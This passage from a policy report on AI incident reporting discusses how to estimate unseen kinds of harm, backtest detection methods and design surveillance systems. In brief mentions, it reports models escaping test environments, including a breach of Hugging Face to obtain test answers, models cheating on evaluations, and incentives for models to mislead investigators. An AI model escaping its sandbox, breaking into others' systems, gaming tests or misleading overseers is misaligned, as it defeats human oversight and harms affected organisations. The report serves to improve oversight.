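A simpler first step for incident databases would be to plot the number of kinds of incident against the number of records. If the curve is still climbing steeply, many kinds are probably missing. The plot requires only dated records and consistent labels. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing catalogues of language model errors give only the final number of types, not how that number grew as researchers examined more errors.

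### Why the estimates could mislead

Both formulas assume that each record is a random draw from everything that happens. But incident reports depend on media coverage, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its study of 1,901 AI incidents. A harm that journalists never cover will not appear even once, however common it is. At best, the estimates describe what the same journalists and volunteers would eventually report.

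Journalists also learn from one another, as fuzzers learn from earlier inputs. After one striking case, reporters look for more, and a kind of harm that had been reported only once (a singleton) soon has five or ten reports. The number of singletons falls, which lowers the estimated chance that the next report will reveal a new kind of harm, even though nobody has learned anything about the harms that remain unseen.

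The set of possible kinds of harm also changes. Under the assumptions Li and colleagues make, the chance of a new failure can only fall as testing continues, but in practice it can rise suddenly. Suppose every kind of harm in a database has occurred at least twice, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If a company then releases the first assistant that books medical appointments, the estimate will still be zero immediately after the release, even though the assistant could cause new kinds of harm.

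The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of harm and what counts as one incident. The chance of a new kind is 0% if all harms belong to a single kind and 100% if every record is its own kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 44 situations, and then into 78, raised the estimated share of situations with too little data. For incidents, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one or many.

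Small changes in record-keeping can therefore have large effects. The table shows what could happen to the 1,000 reports in the earlier example:

| Change | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 30 | 6.0% | 260 |
| Editors enter 20 of the singletons twice | 200 | 40 | 50 | 3.9% | 216 |
| Editors find that 20 singletons are misnamed cases of common kinds | 180 | 40 | 30 | 4.0% | 207 |
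| Editors split 10 of the kinds seen twice into two kinds each | 210 | 80 | 20 | 8.0% | 370 |

Duplicates are a real risk in the OECD monitor, and misnamed singletons in a taxonomy with open labels, such as GMF.

A fixed taxonomy has the opposite weakness. If annotators must choose from 24 subdomains, the only "unseen kinds" are listed subdomains that nobody has used yet. For a database of 1,600 incidents, the formula would probably give a figure near zero, because annotators would have used almost every subdomain many times. That figure would show only that they had used nearly the whole list, but a reader could easily take it to mean that few harms were missing. To estimate the number of novel categories, an analyst has to start with open labels or with groups that software finds in the text.

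For these reasons, neither figure would be a credible measure of all unseen AI harms. An analyst could still use them to compare one year with the next in a single database, if the sources and the rules for sorting harms into kinds stayed the same. A sudden rise in singletons would be a good reason to read those entries.

### Signs that a taxonomy is missing something

Some simpler measures require no assumption about random draws. None gives the size of a blind spot, but each can show editors where to look for one.

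**The size and growth of the residual category.** If "other" holds 30 of 1,000 reports in one quarter and 60 of 1,000 in the next, the increase is much larger than the usual random variation of five or six reports, and editors should read the new reports. A small residual category is weaker evidence that nothing is being missed, because it can stay small when reports are forced into categories that don't fit them.

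The average rate of disagreement between annotators across a whole database is less useful than what the disputed reports have in common. Suppose that two annotators disagree about 100 of 1,000 reports. If the 100 have nothing in common, the definitions are probably vague, but if 15 of them mention cancelled appointments, the list of categories may be missing one.

An analyst can look for differences that the codes miss by taking all the reports with identical codes and checking whether their descriptions fall into separate groups. For example, 40 reports coded as malfunctions in health care might divide into 34 about faulty diagnoses and six about full calendars, a difference the codes don't record. This measure is probably the most useful of the four, because it can reveal that reports were forced into a category that doesn't fit them, even when every annotator agrees.

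**The delay from first case to first category** ranged from about six months for the vaccine syndrome to 33 months for the flood of magazine submissions, although the delays are measured from slightly different starting points. A database could publish its average delay each year, but the average would omit harms that still have no category, which have waited longest. The database could also lower its average by categorizing familiar-looking harms faster, without getting any faster at categorizing the others.

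### A backtest with a hidden category

A backtest could show whether a given method would have found a new kind of harm sooner. Researchers would remove one category from an old taxonomy, as if nobody had thought of it, and see when the method detects cases that belong to it.

1. Choose a category that has enough dated records, such as psychological harm, and delete it from the list.
2. Have annotators who know only the shortened list relabel its records. If the researchers simply left the labels blank, the gaps would give the answer away.
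3. Replay all the records in the order in which the database received them, using only the text available at the time. The date of the event is the wrong one to use, because editors sometimes add incidents that are years old.
4. Fix the method's settings and the definition of success in advance. An alert might count as correct if it points to a group of at least three records, most of which belong to the hidden category.
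5. Record how many hidden cases had arrived before the first correct alert, how long it took, and how many false alarms came first.
6. Repeat the test with other categories, and compare the results with a simple alternative, such as an editor who reads every new record once a month.

Invented results for one hidden category might look like this:

| Setting | Hidden cases before the first correct alert | Time since the first case | False alarms by then |
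|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4 | 3 months | 36 |
| Medium | 9 | 7 months | 10 |
| Strict | 20 | 14 months | 2 |

Checking the 36 false alarms would take 18 hours at half an hour each. That time is well worth spending if the harm is killing people, but perhaps not if it is a minor nuisance. A published result that gave only the three-month delay, or only the two false alarms, would be almost meaningless.

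Some apparent false alarms may be real, because a group that matches no hidden category could be a kind of harm missing from the taxonomy. Somebody should read these groups before counting them as errors.

Language models make hindsight harder to remove. A model from 2026 was probably trained on many articles about chatbots and delusions, and could recognise the third case in a replay of 2023 for that reason alone. Researchers could use a model whose training ended before the first case, though it would be less capable than the one they want to test. They could also plant a small set of invented reports about a harm that nobody has written about.

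A method could be tested more realistically on categories that researchers added later than on categories deleted for the purpose. The taxonomy of organisations' responses to incidents in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* grew from 23 to 32 subcategories. A backtest could give a method the original 23 and check which of the nine additions it proposes. The additions describe responses rather than harms, so success would be encouraging but indirect evidence that the method can find missing categories of harm.

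A good result would probably overstate how well the method works. Schmitz and Rahmann warn that hiding part of a known dataset produces unusually clean test data, and the same is true here. Researchers can remove only categories that somebody has already recognised, defined and collected cases for. Kinds of harm that nobody has named cannot be in the test, and they are likely to be harder to find.

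A backtest also leaves out cases that never entered the database, like 34 of the 40 in the booking assistant example. Researchers could simulate this loss by randomly deleting 85% of the hidden cases and rerunning the test. The medium setting in the table needed nine cases, so the six remaining reports about the clinics would never have produced a correct alert.

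## Should AI have open-ended surveillance for anomalies?

Even a very good detection method can find only what is in the reports it analyzes. Proposals for open-ended surveillance (monitoring meant to find kinds of events that nobody has specified) therefore deal mostly with who should report, what they should report and who should read the results.

### Who proposes what

Gailmard and colleagues want the United States to set up a two-tier reporting system for AI. Developers would have to report a narrow range of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and unintended malicious behaviour by models. Users, and companies that build products on the models, could voluntarily report less severe harms. The proposal draws on 11 existing systems in health, transport and digital safety, which cover events such as vaccine reactions, near collisions between aircraft and thefts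 of personal data.

Gailmard and colleagues would start with a short list of events that developers must report, and lengthen it as the regulator gained experience. Their reasons are mostly practical. Developers know far more than regulators about how their models fail, and a duty to report would narrow that gap. But regulators are short of money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, whereas Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Broad or vague rules could overwhelm such a small agency with trivial reports and discourage companies from reporting properly.

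Starting small makes sense for a new agency, but a list of severe events has the same weakness as the thresholds in California's law. Most new kinds of harm would have to come in through the voluntary tier, and Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. They would also use existing agencies where possible, so reports of a faulty AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff would understand the device better than a general AI office would. However, a new harm that affected several industries could leave only two or three reports at each of several agencies, so the proposal's cross-referencing would be very important.

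Other proposals would collect reports of events that did no harm. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal to make companies report every AI incident and near miss, however minor. Such reports could arrive before anyone is hurt. But an employee has to recognise that harm was close, which is difficult if nobody has seen that kind of harm before.

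Outsiders often notice flaws that AI developers have missed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting these flaws, consulted 49 experts and built a free reporting tool, FLARE-AI. They found that people often don't know where to report a flaw, and that if it affects several companies' models, they may have to fill in a separate form for each company. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. FLARE-AI has a single form with six required fields, which people can send to many developers, agencies and databases at once. They can report any flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

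FLARE-AI's intake is very open, although the tool still uses existing taxonomies to classify flaws and harms. Security researchers who tried early versions on flaws they had found complained, among other things, that some questions lacked an "unknown" option, which the designers then added. The tool does not store reports centrally, which protects reporters but means that nobody sees all the reports together. Each recipient would have to look for patterns in the reports it received. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports.

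In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. They argue that this definition cannot account for AI agents, whose risks depend more on how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they have. They also want incident reporting to cover everyone from the developer to the companies that deploy a model. When a company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, the developer can't see what goes wrong. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open-weight models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In another case, described in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped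 its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

The argument about open models is convincing, because a developer cannot report an event it cannot see. It is less clear who would run the independent system that Matias and Zhang call for. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, independent AI databases lack support from industry and government. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries in that review also have other reporting systems.

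### Four questions instead of a list

Public health has a reporting trigger that needs no category. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may become international emergencies. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current rules. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox. For any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

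1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. If fewer than two are, officials reassess the event when they learn more. An event can be unusual because its cause is unknown, because patients have odd symptoms or because the illness is more severe than expected.

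*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events, such as new pathogens and drug-resistant infections. An investigator answered the questions for each event using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts considered important, a recall of 96%, but also 80 of the other 129, so precision was about 35%. The investigator agreed with the experts about seriousness in half of the cases, about unusualness in 58%, and about travel and trade restrictions in 96%.

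These are good results for a trigger meant to miss very little. But all the events came from a list of emerging diseases that researchers had already recognised, so the test could not show what happens when nobody recognises that an event is new.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the Hugging Face breach in enough detail to try the questions on it. Adapted to AI, they might look like this:

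| Question | Answer for the breach |
|---|---|
| Could the harm be serious? | Yes. The damage was limited, but models that can break into a company unaided could do much more. |
| Was the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. The models escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. |
| Could it happen with other models or at other companies? | Yes. METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. |
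| Could it lead governments or companies to restrict the system? | Perhaps. |

Two yes answers are enough to require a report, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach. Its staff would not have needed to decide first whether the models had deceived the company or shown a material increase in catastrophic risk, as they must under California's law. Arnold and Llerena criticise such conditions because people often can't tell whether they apply without the information a report would contain. They would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including anything unexpected.

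The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake would also be reportable, since they were unexpected and the mistake could recur.

The third question would need to be stricter for AI. A disease has to travel, but people all over the world may already be using the same model, so the answer would almost always be yes. One other yes would then be enough for a report, and an agency might receive one for every odd chatbot reply. Gomez and colleagues had a similar problem with their framework, because widespread harms such as chatbots' effects on mental health always met its cross-border criteria. Requiring a second case, or a specific reason to expect one, would make the question more useful.

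An advantage of the second question is that its answer changes as events become familiar. An agent's first escape from a test environment is unusual, but by the fiftieth, escapes are familiar enough that an agency could move them to its ordinary list of reportable events. Similarly, a drug reaction stops being unexpected once it is on the label.

For this to help, people outside AI companies would also have to answer the questions. The company behind a booking assistant sees successful bookings, so it would probably answer no to all four. A clinic manager with a full calendar and an empty waiting room would answer yes to the second question. After phoning another clinic with the same problem, the manager would also answer yes to the third.

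### From a strange report to a new category

An agency could combine methods that already exist into six steps:

1. People describe the event in their own words before they see any categories, and say what surprised them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports, so staff should be able to ask follow-up questions.
2. Each month, a named person reads everything under "other", plus a random sample from the named categories in case editors have forced unfamiliar events into them.
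3. Software groups all the reports by meaning, whatever their category, and lists groups that are new or growing quickly.
4. A small panel of experts reviews these groups and the strangest single reports, and asks developers for relevant records.
5. If the panel suspects a new kind of harm, it publishes a provisional category with a plain name and a definition that assumes no cause. The category expires after six months unless the panel renews it.
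6. Software applies the category to all the old reports, and staff check a sample. Developers search their own usage records for similar cases.

Suppose that 2,000 reports arrive each month and that 200 of them go under "other". The costs might be roughly as follows:

| Step | Staff time in a month | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 2,000 reports at 2 minutes each: 67 hours | Independent organisation |
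| Reading "other" and a sample | 300 reports at 5 minutes each: 25 hours | Independent organisation |
| Clustering | Two days for an engineer: 16 hours | Independent organisation for reports, developers for usage records |
| Expert review | 10 groups, three experts, 2 hours each: 60 hours | Government body with outside experts |
| Provisional category | Three people for two days: 48 hours | Government body with outside experts |
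| Recoding | Checking 100 reports at 5 minutes each: 8 hours | Independent organisation and developers |

The total is 224 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs, and less in months without a new category. These figures are guesses, and they leave out managers, lawyers and the developers' own searches. Computing would add little to the cost, judging by what Anthropic paid to run Clio.

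An independent organisation seems best for receiving reports because people may not want to confess a mistake to a regulator. In American aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system in collaboration with the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, but it gives people who report immunity from such penalties.

The expert panel would need a government's legal powers because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot analyse incident records that developers keep to themselves. But the experts need not be officials. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that began in 1998. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and did so faster than the FDA alone. Only developers can search their users' conversations, but others should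 also judge whether a pattern is a new harm.

In the booking example, six reports reached the database. Under this arrangement, someone would read the one filed under "other" within a month, and clustering could connect it with the five that editors had filed elsewhere. The nine harmed patients who reported nothing would still be missing from the database, unless clinics also knew about the form and had a reason to use it.

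### Objections and replies

As in cybersecurity, most alerts about new kinds of harm would be false alarms. WHO deals with a similar problem on a much larger scale. The *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reports that WHO screened 666,000 raw signals in the week of 15–21 June, selected 36 for detailed assessment and verified four new events. WHO screened 760,000 signals and verified five events the next week, and screened 672,000 and verified two the week after. Over the three weeks, there were about 190,000 raw signals for each new event.

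WHO can cope with this volume because it discards nearly everything at the first stage. An AI agency could do the same. A false alarm that takes a reader five minutes does much less damage than one that leads to a public warning. But many of WHO's events are probably outbreaks of familiar diseases, which are easier to recognise than a new kind of harm. Edelstein and colleagues also warn that low precision could become a problem if governments reported many more events.

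Reporters may get tired of filling in forms. The systems that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields, and in the consultation, reporters wanted simple forms, while recipients wanted detail. A short form with follow-up questions for the most promising reports is a reasonable compromise. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice while staff are still dealing with an incident and a fuller report afterwards. Companies could also combine less urgent events in periodic reports.

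Privacy is harder to protect because looking for unfamiliar harms means searching conversations that show no sign of a known problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover sensitive information even from records a company has tried to anonymise. Developers could keep the conversations in-house and share only descriptions of groups of them. This is safer, but, as with Clio, leaving out the smallest groups could hide a new harm.

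A company may also fear that a candid report will be used against it in court. Gailmard and colleagues recommend protecting companies that report promptly and openly, provided there was no wilful negligence or misconduct. A victim could object that this lets companies escape responsibility by confessing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* partly answers this objection. Reporting systems meant for learning often require the opposite design from those meant for accountability, so a country may need a separate system for each. A law could also keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts with other evidence. Longpre and colleagues stress that outside researchers need legal protection too.

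Some companies will try to obscure alarming events in their reports. They could list one among hundreds of trivial events, or describe it so blandly that nobody notices. Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

Collecting reports from several groups is probably the best defence. In American aviation, most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. Similarly, if an AI company stayed silent about an event, a customer or a victim such as Hugging Face might still report it, but not if the event was visible only inside the company.

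Looking for anomalies also takes time away from helping people whom known harms are hurting now. Gailmard and colleagues concede that even their short list could draw scarce resources towards more speculative harms, and that existing risks such as bias remain important. Giving open-ended surveillance a fixed budget answers much of this objection. An agency with a hundred employees could easily spare one or two to look for new kinds of harm, but an agency with three should probably count scams first. A new category should also prompt an investigation before it gets more funding, because the number of reports doesn't show how common a harm is.

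### Comparing the options

| Option | What it would catch | Likely delay | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of severe events, voluntary reports of the rest | Listed events, plus whatever people volunteer | Days for listed events, unpredictable for others | Low for the agency at first | Long use in medicine and transport |
| Near-miss reporting | Warnings that somebody recognises | Days to weeks | Moderate, with many more reports | Normal in aviation, but not widely adopted for AI |
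| Flaw reports from users and researchers | Problems that outsiders notice and trace to AI | Days after somebody notices | Low | Expert consultation and trials of early versions, but no data on reporting rates |
| Reporting by everyone who builds or runs AI | Failures of open models and agents that developers can't see | Unknown | High, because it involves many small organisations | Recent cases that show the gap |
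| Four-question trigger | Unfamiliar events that may be serious or recur | Days after somebody notices | Moderate, with many false alarms | Flagged 44 of 46 important disease events, plus 80 others |
| Monthly reading and clustering | Patterns across reports, including misfiled ones | One to several months | One or two staff and a little computing | Has found hidden abuse and unfamiliar harms, but nobody has tested its speed |

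A government could combine these options, since the first five produce reports and the sixth finds patterns in them. Monthly reading and clustering would be the easiest to start, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor already hold thousands of records and reading them requires no new law. Researchers could also run a backtest on those records before any government pays for a larger system.
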